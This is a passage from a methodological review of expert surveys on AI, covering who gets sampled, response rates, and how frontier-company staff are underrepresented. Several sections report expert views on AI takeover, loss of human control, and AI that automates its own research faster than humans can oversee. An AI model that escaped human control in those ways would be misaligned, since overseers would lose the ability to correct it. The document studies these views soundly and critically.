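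How much closer to the truth the elite must be depends on the size of the conference authors' shared error. A forecast's expected squared error is the square of the group's shared error plus the square of the random error from sampling. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 34 years, the random error in the average is about 6.3 years for the 29 people in the elite sample and 0.8 years for the 1,714 conference authors. If the conference authors' shared error is 5 years, the elite sample does worse on average even if the elite as a whole is exactly right. If it is 10 years, the elite's shared error must be below about 7.8 years for the elite sample to do better. If it is 20 years, the elite's must be below about 19.

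The small sample is therefore a serious problem only if the large group is nearly right. Few people would claim that its HLMI forecasts are, since in 2023 they shifted by 17 years depending on the format of the question. If the goal is accuracy, the case for an elite sample depends almost entirely on whether its members are closer to the truth. No one can yet check that for long-range AI forecasts, and in other fields rank and citations have been weak guides to accuracy. If the goal is to describe what leading researchers believe, or to show that they differ from everyone else, 29 answers are too few.

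Citation counts are also an odd way to find people with inside knowledge, because those who see new models first may work for companies that publish little. Such people are most useful when they explain their reasons and give details that others can check, and an answer that gives only a date includes neither.

A team that mainly wants to compare leaders with the rest of the field can use a general survey. If ESPAI's team had looked up citations for all 1,714 people who forecast HLMI in 2023, each quarter would have held about 430 people, and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect would have fallen from 18 years to about six and a half.

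## Sampling the wider population of AI and computing professionals

Most people who work with AI do not publish at NeurIPS or appear in a citation ranking. They adapt existing models for hospitals and banks, teach programming, write technical standards or advise governments. Researchers who want to know how AI will spread through ordinary workplaces, or which rules the profession would accept, have good reason to survey them, because their decisions affect both.

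Even among researchers, only some publish at the leading conferences. For their 2024 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv over about four years, more than seven times as many as were on ESPAI's 2023 list. The arXiv list is longer partly because it covers a longer period, but also because it includes scientists and engineers who apply AI in their own fields and social scientists who study it.

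The oldest known survey of expectations about human-level AI used a fairly broad group too. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists who, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, worked in or close to machine intelligence. Similar numbers put human-level intelligence 20 years away, 50 years away and more than 50 years away. About as many called the risk of an AI takeover negligible as called it substantial. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that almost three quarters of the forecasts had not yet been proved wrong. The 50-year date passed in 2022, so only the forecasts of more than 50 years could still be right. Michie's article gives little detail about the method, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself, so nobody can tell which computer scientists the 67 represented.

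### Authors and speakers at 21 conferences

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defined AI experts as people living in the United States whose work or research relates to AI and who had presented or published at one of 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. The range of conferences was unusually wide. It included NeurIPS and AAAI, but also trade events such as AI & Big Data Expo North America, a summit on language processing in healthcare, and meetings on government and law.

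Pew's list also included FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics of AI. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that ESPAI left both out. She also suspected that surveys like this get more responses from junior people, who have less e-mail to answer, and a longer list of conferences can't solve that problem. She ignored her own invitation to ESPAI, as she generally does when strangers e-mail to ask for more work.

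Pew found 8,377 names and e-mail addresses for 7,933 of them, and 1,013 people completed the survey. Its 12% response rate counts people without an address as nonrespondents, unlike ESPAI's 15%. The first 600 invitations, sent in August 2024, drew very few responses. Pew then waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation and tested a $25 gift card on 400 people before offering it to everyone else.

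The respondents were less varied than the list of conferences suggests. Two thirds worked at a college or university, 21% worked for a private company and 2% for a government, and 40% were students. NeurIPS and AAAI probably supplied most of the names, because each has thousands of authors, while a trade event may have a hundred or so speakers. Pew's methodology gives no count for each conference, so readers can't tell how many names came from the other 19. A team that wants practitioners to affect the results has to set a quota for them or report them separately, because researchers from the big conferences will otherwise far outnumber them.

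These experts were far more hopeful than the public. Of those surveyed, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of US adults. 20% thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans, compared with 35% of adults.

The experts' answers differed more by gender than by employer. In Pew's survey, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect, compared with 63% of company staff and 55% of university staff. Women made up 21% of Pew's respondents but, according to AI Impacts, only around one in ten of the people ESPAI surveys. With ESPAI's proportion of women, the overall share of Pew's experts expecting a positive effect would have been about three points higher than 56%.

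Pew could not correct for such imbalances. It weights its surveys of the public to match census figures, but no comparable figures exist for AI experts, so it left their answers unweighted and warned that they represent only the people who responded. It still gives a margin of sampling error of 3.1 points. Pew invited everyone it had an address for instead of drawing a random sample, so the margin is meaningful only if the 12% who answered were in effect a random selection of those invited.

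Later reports often drop these warnings. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* takes Pew's 2024 figures from a Stanford University report, which states that 73% of experts expect AI to be good for jobs, compared with 23% of US adults. The article compares Pew's experts to the crowd at a conference run by the chipmaker Nvidia, which is unfair because Nvidia's event was not one of the 21 conferences Pew used, and Pew invited authors and speakers, not all attendees. But the article is right that readers need to know how Pew defined an expert before they conclude that knowledge makes people optimistic. People who expect AI to do good are also more likely to choose a career in it.

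### The University College London survey and its critic

O'Donovan and colleagues first published their results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and then in more detail in their 2026 paper. They chose arXiv partly because researchers outside universities, such as those at companies and public bodies, also use it. Even so, 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Respondents worked in 92 countries. Of those who named a country, 11% worked in Britain and only 8% in China, although China's AI research community is far larger. This may be partly because the survey was available only in English and came from a British university.

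In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that this survey was worse than ESPAI in most relevant ways. She leads ESPAI, so she has an interest in the comparison. So do O'Donovan and colleagues, who write that ESPAI's framing undermines the value of its findings and point out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs it. Readers can check Grace's main points against the 2026 paper, which was published after she wrote.

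She is right that the response was low, at 4.3% of the people invited, but her comparison with ESPAI's 15% exaggerates the difference because the two surveys counted responses and invitations differently. When every address is counted in both surveys, 5.3% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited finished the questionnaire, compared with 13.2% in the 2023 ESPAI. ESPAI's rate was therefore about two and a half times as high, rather than three and a half. ESPAI paid its respondents and sent at least four reminders, while O'Donovan and colleagues paid nothing and sent two.

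A higher response rate also reduces bias less than it seems to. If respondents and nonrespondents differ by ten percentage points on some question, a survey with a 4% response rate is off by 9.6 points and one with a 15% rate by 8.5. The size of the difference between the two groups matters far more. Grace's better criticism is therefore that O'Donovan and colleagues report no attempt to measure that difference. The 2026 paper supports this criticism. It accepts that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer, but it does not compare respondents with nonrespondents, whereas ESPAI did.

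Her complaint that the population is "not transparent" is now only partly true. The 2026 paper names four arXiv categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language), gives the dates of the search, and says that the team drew the invitees at random, so another team could follow the same rule. But the search produced 43,325 articles, about 870 a month, which seems low for four such busy categories. The paper doesn't say whether these were all the articles or a selection. It also doesn't say how the team found nearly 100,000 e-mail addresses.

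Grace is also right that the analysis excluded about 20% of completed surveys, since 5,318 people finished and it used 4,260 of their responses. According to the paper, the team kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, so missing consent seems to account for all 1,058 exclusions. It is odd that a fifth of the people who finished had not given consent, and a fault in the form may be the cause. But a university can't use answers without consent, and a team can't use this rule to discard answers it dislikes.

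O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer up to three. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk came to 3.4%. This is the survey's most quoted result, and the team presents it as a corrective to the attention existential risk gets.

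The figure is low partly because the team divided the answers into narrow categories. Alignment and control, which covers worries about whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control, is a separate category at 4.0%. So are advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Depending on how much these categories overlap, between 4% and 12% of answers mention at least one of the five. At 12%, the group would rank ahead of malicious use, though some of the vaguer answers may have nothing to do with catastrophe. The team did combine categories for concerns about how people use AI, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

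The format of the question matters even more. The same survey also let respondents tick as many harms as they liked from a list. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, almost nine times the 8.8% who named misinformation as their greatest worry. So the 3.4% figure for existential risk doesn't measure how many researchers take that risk seriously.

People on a broad list may also differ in how much they work on AI. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents how much their jobs involve AI, 75% said mostly, 20% somewhat and almost 5% slightly. The team compared respondents' worries by gender, sector and three attitudes. Company staff named hype more often than university researchers did (7% against 4%), and women named bias twice as often as men (8% against 4%). The team did not compare the worries of people who work mostly, somewhat and slightly on AI, which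 would have helped to show whether a broader sample changes the results.

Karanam, a member of the team, writes that these answers are valuable for showing how the people closest to AI see its risks, not for predicting what will happen. A broad list suits that aim well, but it would be harder to defend as a source of forecasts, because many people on it use AI as a tool and have no special knowledge of where it is heading.

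### Neighbouring professions and a society's members

A survey can also include a neighbouring profession and ask everyone the same questions. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh surveyed AI researchers, roboticists and interested non-experts. The median AI researcher gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2061, the median roboticist by 2065 and the median non-expert by 2039. Roboticists are largely missing from ESPAI's list, but the four-year difference suggests that adding them would change its forecast only slightly. The non-experts took part because the subject interested them, so they may have been more excited about AI than the general public.

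A survey team can also choose its sample by job title. In 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed just over 200 computer science professors. Departments publish the names of their professors, so such a list is much easier to complete and check than a list of AI researchers. It also includes people who teach computing and whom officials often consult. But a computer science professor may work on databases or network security and know recent AI mainly as a user, while the list omits students and company staff who build AI systems. The results therefore describe the views of senior computing academics, only some of whom do AI research.

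Learned societies have ready-made lists of members, and AAAI (2025) used its own to run a survey for a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who responded, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. More than half were in North America. AAAI's account of the survey does not include the number of people invited, so readers cannot calculate a response rate.

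The best-known result is that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents could choose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions about, and slightly over 55% chose reasoning. If a similar share chose AGI, the 76% is based on about 260 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly five points. Self-selection is a bigger concern than the size of the group, because people who chose the topic may have stronger views on AGI, in either direction, than those who skipped it.

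The association's long history may also have affected the answer, because many of its members come from older branches of AI that use explicit rules and logic. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 62% thought that such methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system that reasons like a person. People with this view would naturally doubt that scaling up today's neural networks is enough. The Decoder, a technology news site, presented the result as scepticism about language models, but the question covered all current approaches.

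### Two polls with undescribed lists

Playtech reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll think AGI already exists, another 24.3% expect it within two years, and 19.4% expect it within three to five. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031, more than a decade before the 2024 ESPAI's 2042. On policy, 39.2% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems and another 15.7% wanted to pause it.

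If the 103 were a random sample of AI researchers, these percentages would have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, and the poll would still be quite informative. The published description says only that the respondents had written or contributed to papers on AI, including papers without peer review. It does not say where Cybernews found them or how many people it asked, and neither can be worked out from the percentages. If Cybernews wrote to 150 authors picked at random and 103 replied, the poll is better in some respects than any of the large surveys. If it wrote to 10,000, or posted a link and waited, the 103 are mostly people who wanted to share their views on AI in a month when the news covered it heavily.

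The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and some thought nobody knows enough to give a number.

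Omni's summary gives no rule for choosing the 50. The division among them is a finding if the newspaper wrote to every professor of AI in the region, but it reflects the newspaper's choice if it picked people known for their views in order to show a range. The three mathematicians are 6% of the respondents, but without the rule, that figure can't be used to estimate how common their view is among Nordic researchers. They also work at the same university and may have discussed the subject, so their answers may not be independent.

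Both polls show that some researchers hold these views, which a journalist can show without a sampling frame. To claim that a particular share of researchers hold them, the pollster has to publish how it made its list, how many people it invited and how many answered, which would take two or three sentences.

### Whether a broader sample changes the answer

There is little sign that broader samples give later dates for human-level AI, though most broad surveys did not ask for dates. In Walsh's survey, the roboticists gave almost the same date as the AI researchers, and the non-experts gave a much earlier one. This suggests that sampling well beyond the field could make the forecast earlier. The Cybernews dates are earlier than ESPAI's, but Cybernews asked almost two years later and set an easier test. It asked about a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual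 tasks, while ESPAI asked about doing every task better and more cheaply. The timing, the easier test or the unknown list Cybernews sampled from could explain the gap.

The questions in the broad surveys differ so much that their answers can't be compared with each other either.

| Survey | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Whether AGI is inevitable, with no definition and no date | 51% agreed, 24% disagreed |
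| AAAI | Whether scaling up current approaches will produce AGI | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| Cybernews, reported by Playtech | When AGI will exist | 66% said it already does or will within five years |
| Cybernews, reported by Playtech | Whether AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52% said yes |
| Pew Research Center | How likely AI is to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 20% said extremely or very likely |

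One person could agree that AGI is inevitable, doubt that scaling will produce it, and expect it within five years because they think someone will find a better method. The 76% and the 52% don't necessarily show that scepticism fell between the AAAI survey and late 2026, because someone could think both that scaling won't be enough and that AGI needs only a series of smaller improvements, not a fundamental breakthrough.

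Respondents in the broad surveys raise mainly misuse, misinformation and jobs as concerns, whereas ESPAI is best known for its figures on extinction. These results are compatible, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, like the median respondent in the 2023 ESPAI, would probably not call major harm very likely and could easily worry more about misinformation. The surveys would probably have differed in this way even with the same respondents, since ESPAI respondents were asked directly about extinction, while O'Donovan and colleagues let people raise it themselves.

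Separating the two causes would require an experiment. A team could invite conference authors and a broader group of AI professionals, and give a random half of each group ESPAI's question on extinction and the other half the open question about their greatest worry. The team could then compare the groups' answers to the same question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the groups, it would need at most about 390 answers to each question from each group, or roughly 1,600 in all, which is less than half the number O'Donovan and colleagues collected.

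## Reaching researchers at frontier AI companies

The people who build the most capable models are among the hardest AI researchers to survey. They may not be on a list made from publications, and if they are, they may not answer.

### Why publication lists miss them

Surveyors who use conference lists find people through their papers, but much of the work at frontier companies is never published. An engineer who keeps a training run going on thousands of chips can contribute a great deal to the finished model and still have no publications. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their best methods from rivals. They now publish less at conferences, which is why ESPAI's organisers warned in 2024 about missing frontier staff.

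When a company does describe a model, it often publishes its own report. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists more than 200 authors, but being listed there didn't qualify anyone for ESPAI's list because the report isn't a conference paper. O'Donovan and colleagues could in principle have found these authors through the report, since OpenAI posted it on arXiv.

Such reports offer a simple way to measure the gap. If ESPAI's team looked up 200 of the people credited in the GPT-4 report and found 60 of them on its 2023 list, the list would cover roughly 30% of those credited, give or take six points. This check would be imperfect, since a report may credit people who do no research and leave out some who do. But it would be more informative than industry's share of conference papers, discussed in a later section, because other companies may publish more while the frontier companies publish less.

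Companies may also hold back the models themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report on the 25 interviews mentioned earlier, held in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would release AI systems that could speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such systems for their own use, four expected a public release, and six thought it was more complicated, for example because companies differ. The paper's abstract instead says that 17 of 25 expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use. The two counts conflict, because even adding all six people with mixed views to the first group gives only 16.

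The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. In ten, people pointed out that computing power used for customers can't also be used for research. Ten interviews also included the opposite argument, that companies will have to release what they build because they need revenue and investors. These are predictions, not a record of what companies have withheld. Still, a company that won't sell a model for fear of helping its rivals is unlikely to publish the method behind it. The more a company keeps secret, the more information a survey misses if it doesn't reach the company's staff.

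### Why those on the list may not answer

Grace and colleagues reported that industry's share of the respondents to the 2023 ESPAI was 61% of its share of the nonrespondents. This ratio can be converted into a response rate for industry, using the overall response rate of 15%. If industry made up a share *x* of the nonrespondents, it made up 0.61*x* of the respondents and 0.15 × 0.61*x* + 0.85*x*, or about 0.94*x*, of everyone contacted. Its response rate was therefore 0.15 × 0.61*x* / 0.94*x*, or just under 10%, whatever *x* is.

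The ratio comes from fairly small samples, and the team had to guess people's workplaces. If 30% of the nonrespondents worked in industry, the 95% interval for the ratio would be about 48% to 78%. The shortfall is therefore probably real, but it could be quite a bit larger or smaller than the headline figure.

In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, people with no academic job were underrepresented. They were 20% of respondents and 32% of nonrespondents, a ratio of 63%, very close to ESPAI's 61%. Academics made up the other 80% of respondents and 68% of nonrespondents. The share working in industry was nearly the same in both groups, at 35% of respondents and 36% of nonrespondents, but some of those people also had academic jobs. If ESPAI's team counted people with two jobs as academics, both surveys underrepresented people who work only outside universities.

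Doctoral students probably account for part of the difference, since in 2019 they were 33% of respondents and 20% of nonrespondents. But academics were still more likely to respond when Zhang and colleagues controlled for student status, citations and several other traits.

All these figures describe industry as a whole, which also includes researchers working on fraud detection at banks, on driver assistance at carmakers and at small start-ups. If a fifth of the industry researchers on ESPAI's list worked at frontier companies, the overall response rate of just under 10% could reflect rates of 2% among them and 11.6% among the rest, or 20% among them and 7.1% among the rest. Frontier staff probably respond less than average, though no published response rate confirms this, because $50 is a weak incentive for someone on a very high salary and their employers may discourage them from discussing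 their work.

The industry researchers who answered in 2023 gave human extinction or a similar catastrophe a median probability of 5%, the same as academics. They were slightly more hopeful about HLMI, giving an extremely good outcome a median probability of 12.75%, compared with 10% among academics.

The evidence on timing is weaker. In the 2019 survey, academics expected to wait about 19% longer for human-level machine intelligence than otherwise similar people in industry. The 95% interval runs from 16% shorter to 69% longer, so the data are consistent with no difference or a very large one.

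### What the gap does to an average

The earlier formula for coverage error, missing share times difference in views, also works for a group that is underrepresented but not absent. The missing share is then *p* − *s*, where *p* is the group's share of the target population and *s* is its share of the sample. To use invented figures, suppose frontier staff are 10% of AI researchers but only 2% of the sample, and they expect HLMI 15 years earlier than other researchers. The survey's average would then be 0.08 × 15 = 1.2 years too late.

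The table shows the error for other invented figures. In each row, the group's share of the sample is a fifth of its true share.

| Share of researchers | Share of sample | Error if they forecast 5 years earlier | 15 years earlier | 30 years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.2 years | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 10% | 2% | 0.4 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 4% | 0.8 years | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |

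Even the largest error in the table is well below the 17-year effect of ESPAI's question format. A median is safer still, because it isn't affected by how extreme the missing people's views are. In the 10% example, the missing staff are about 8% of all researchers. If all of them gave earlier dates than the sample's median, the true median would be at about the 46th percentile of the answers the team received, instead of the 50th.

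Frontier staff can be missing from a sample because the contact list omits them or because they don't respond, and the two effects multiply. If the list includes every other researcher but only 30% of frontier staff, and the listed staff respond 61% as often as others, a frontier researcher is only 18% as likely as any other researcher to end up in the sample. Frontier staff who make up 10% of all researchers would then make up 2% of respondents. If reminders raised the listed staff's response rate to match everyone else's, that share would rise to 3.2%. Completing the list without changing response rates would raise it to 6.3%, so in this example finding the missing names would help much more than sending extra reminders.

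A team could instead give the few frontier staff in its sample more weight, counting each of them five times so that their 2% becomes 10%. But it would need to know their true share, and there is no register to get it from. The staff who answered would also have to resemble those who didn't, and people who publish at conferences and fill in long surveys may well be the most academic members of their companies.

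The omission matters little for a survey of average opinion, but it is a serious problem for a team that wants to learn what insiders know. If 2% of the respondents in the 2023 ESPAI worked at frontier companies, about 56 people did. Only about 34 of them would have forecast HLMI, because not everyone received the question. Given the spread of answers estimated earlier, their average forecast would have a margin of error of about 11 years either way.

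### The interviews of 2025

Field and colleagues sought out company researchers rather than relying on a list to include them. Of the 25 people they interviewed, seven worked at frontier companies and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, three worked at other companies and two at non-profits. Interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Interviewees were anonymous, could skip questions and could check their quotations before publication. Many company researchers would presumably have refused without these terms.

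Twenty of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were concerned that AI systems would design better AI systems, which would then design still better ones, faster than anyone could follow or control. Many thought this would make the other risks worse by speeding up everything AI can do.

That 80% is not an estimate of the share of AI researchers, or of frontier staff, who hold this view. Field and colleagues recruited people through papers and workshops on the subject and through personal contacts, including some made in a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. People found in these ways have usually thought about the subject and often worry about it. The interviewers also discussed the automation of AI research at length before asking how it compared with other risks, which would tend to make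 it seem more pressing.

The result also doesn't mainly reflect the views of insiders. Only seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies at the time, so at least 13 of the 20 who saw a severe risk did not.

Most frontier staff saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of current systems, while academics more often thought it would need a conceptual breakthrough. Former frontier staff were split. All the frontier staff said that they and their colleagues regularly discuss AI that improves itself, and that these conversations are encouraged. Academics had often given the idea little thought, and one doctoral student said that raising it at a university could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

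The division wasn't complete. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, while one company researcher expected gradual change with no single moment of takeoff. The groups were also small, with seven frontier staff and nine academics. Even if all seven frontier staff had seen a clear path, the difference would be statistically significant only if at most four of the academics had too. Field and colleagues used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to sort the interviewees by their answers for the figures that compare the groups. One member of the team drew up the broader themes alone, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have found the same ones.

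Field and colleagues also define "frontier company" narrowly, limiting it to xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves out every Chinese developer. A professor from China told them that Chinese companies concentrate on applications and that people there mostly regard an intelligence explosion as impossible or years away. If that is right, a survey that included Chinese companies might find a smaller gap between company staff and academics.

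The interviews are most useful for the reasons people gave. One person who had worked at a frontier company explained that staff remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and which objections from that time turned out to be wrong. A questionnaire where people could only give a date would not have collected that explanation. An outsider can check it by looking up the old objections.

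### Surveys of a company's own staff

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues surveyed employees of a frontier AI company, comparing Anthropic staff with US adults. A company has a complete list of its employees, which no outside team can get, so a staff survey can in principle eliminate coverage error for that company. If managers give people time to answer, it can also have a far higher response rate than a survey e-mailed by a stranger.

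A company's survey of its own staff also has problems that an outside survey avoids. Employees may doubt that their answers are anonymous and give the answers they think their managers want. The company can decide not to publish results that embarrass it. Staff also include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, who have no special knowledge of how to train a model. One company's staff can't represent those of other companies, because companies differ in what they build and whom they attract.

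It would be better if an outside team wrote the questions and several companies sent them to all their research staff in the same week. The answers would go straight to the team, and the companies would agree beforehand to let it publish the results, whatever they were. The team could report how many people each company invited and how many answered, but combine the companies' answers so that nobody could identify an individual or work out one company's plans.

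Without the companies' help, a team can start from the author lists of technical reports and ask each respondent to suggest colleagues. This reaches people who haven't published papers, but it favours people with many contacts, much as sampling from papers favours people who write many of them. The team can reduce this bias by asking each respondent how many colleagues could have suggested them and giving less weight to those with higher numbers.

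### Why open letters are not surveys

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, can't substitute for a survey of insiders. Nobody drew a sample, and there is no count of the people who read the letter and decided not to sign, so neither a response rate nor a margin of error can be calculated.

If 500 of the 5,000 researchers at frontier companies sign a letter, and the signatures are genuine, then at least 10% of the researchers were willing to support it in public. The share who agree with it could be anything from 10% to 100%. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, disliked one sentence, never seen it, or agreed with all of it but not wanted their employer to see their name.

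People can also respond to a letter only by signing it. Someone who thinks a proposal is probably right but badly timed can't say so, and someone who strongly opposes it can't be distinguished from someone who was away. Signatures tend to spread among friends and colleagues, so a long list from one company may be the result of one person's effort to collect them. Letters work well for campaigns, which aim to show support rather than measure it.

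A warning letter signed by named researchers at a frontier company shows that some people there are worried, but a survey is needed to find out how common the worry is. Two widely publicised letters about AI risk appeared in 2023, and ESPAI's round that October then measured how common such worry was among conference authors. Grace and colleagues could therefore say that the concern went well beyond a small number of experts.

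### How much weight inside knowledge deserves

Company staff can know about a new model months before outsiders see it. According to Field and colleagues, OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4. An employee surveyed during those months would have known important things about the model that conference authors did not.

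The effect such a lead should have on a long-range forecast depends on how fast opinion is changing. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, about 14 months apart, the 50% year for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. At that rate, people six months ahead of the news would give dates five or six years earlier than everyone else. Between 2016 and 2022, the date moved by only one year, so a six-month lead would have made almost no difference. Early access alone could not easily explain a 15-year gap between insiders and outsiders unless the insiders had seen something extraordinary.

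Some of the gap would probably come from who takes these jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the risk of overrepresenting optimists as a weakness of expert surveys. Frontier companies are an extreme case. Several people told Field and colleagues that strong believers in the technology often leave universities to join these companies. As with the AGI conferences, a survey can't separate what researchers learned at the companies from what they already believed.

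Financial interest is a further reason for caution, because many employees own shares in their company that will be worth more if powerful AI comes soon. Deliberate exaggeration is unlikely, since an anonymous survey answer won't raise the share price. More plausibly, people find it easier to believe a forecast that would make them rich and their work historic. The same interest should make them play down the dangers, since a belief that AI is dangerous invites regulation. Financial interest is therefore not the obvious explanation when staff describe severe risks from their own products, although some critics think talk of danger also advertises how powerful the products are.

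Former staff are useful respondents because they have inside knowledge and no longer depend on the company for a salary. But some still hold shares, some left because they disagreed with the company, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. A survey that includes both current and former staff should report the two groups separately and record when each former employee left.

Confidentiality limits what staff at frontier AI companies can say. Those who know most about an unreleased model may be the least free to discuss it, so the people who answer a survey may know less than those who refuse. Question wording can help a little. Staff might break a contract by saying whether their next model can do a certain task. If the survey instead asks for the probability that, by next June, some company will announce a model that can do the task, they can use what they know without stating it, provided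 the survey team publishes only the combined figure.

When researchers share a culture, agreement among many of them is weaker evidence than it looks. Interviewees said that colleagues tend to think alike, as one would expect of people who hear the same internal talks and discuss the same results over lunch. If the errors in people's forecasts have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* forecasts is equivalent to the average of only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 colleagues are equivalent to about nine independent forecasters, and 1,000 to about ten. This is a reason to survey people at several companies and several universities before adding another hundred from any one of them. It doesn't favour academics' forecasts, because academics also share a culture, in which scepticism earns respect.

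The best way to find out how much inside knowledge improves forecasts is to have frontier staff and conference authors predict the same outcomes over the next 12 months, such as scores on public tests, release dates and company revenue, and compare their accuracy. LEAP, which the next section describes, already has technical staff from frontier companies on its panel. If insiders do better on questions about the next few months but no better on those a year away, that would give a rough idea of how far ahead their knowledge helps.

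## Combining several expert groups in one survey

Conference authors understand how models work, but economists probably know more about how slowly businesses adopt new tools, and company staff see the newest models before either group does. A team that wants all this knowledge can recruit each group separately, ask everyone the same questions and report each group's answers side by side. Unlike in a survey with a single list, the recruiters then decide how large each group will be, and those sizes affect any figure that combines the groups.

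### How LEAP found its experts

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, aims to include the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes four groups, each recruited from its own list. The recruiters widened all four lists when too few people joined. The last column counts people who completed at least one of the first three surveys.

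| Group | Where recruiters found people | First list | Widened list | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Highly cited AI authors in each age band, authors of the top-rated papers at leading conferences | 454 | 719 | 61 |
| Economists | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, a standing US panel of economists, economics conferences on AI | 391 | 773 | 66 |
| Industry staff | Contributors to frontier models, employees of AI companies that had raised large sums | 561 | 1,640 | 57 |
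| Policy researchers | Research staff of institutions prominent in AI policy | 367 | 881 | 96 |

About 11% of the people on the policy list took part, compared with 3.5% of those on the industry list. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy, which probably appeals more to a think-tank researcher than to an engineer at OpenAI.

The recruiters also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI and 172 people whom other invitees had recommended. Recommended people had to qualify for one of the four groups or have more than 1,000 citations (more than 300 for doctoral students and postgraduate researchers). This rule excluded only seven of those who enrolled.

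When people joined, LEAP sorted them again by their current main job, so a computer scientist who had moved to an AI company became industry staff. The panel then had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Some of them skip surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 industry staff, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers.

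Only 20 of the 76 industry staff worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the industry group's answers are a poor guide to what staff at frontier AI companies believe.

### Where the groups agree and differ on timing

LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, was its latest on the timing of AI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a very good professional (better than 90% of their peers) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The next two surveys, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, concentrate on dangers and benefits.

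The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. This three-year gap is small compared with the experts' uncertainty, as their median dates for a 25% and a 75% chance were 2039 and 2065. The public differed more from both groups, with its median member expecting AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2037, seven years later than the median expert and nine years later than the median superforecaster.

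The 2050 date is easy to misread because it assumes AGI arrives before 2100. With a 20% chance that it doesn't, an overall even chance requires a conditional probability of 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' answers for 2050 and 2065. Their overall 50% year is therefore roughly 2057. The estimate is approximate because the figures are medians of separate answers.

The institute's summary of the eighth survey treats the experts as one group, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compares the four professions across the first three surveys. All four gave similar chances that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The medians across all experts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Individuals disagreed far more than the professions did. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave a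 chance of 10% or below, and another quarter gave 50% or above.

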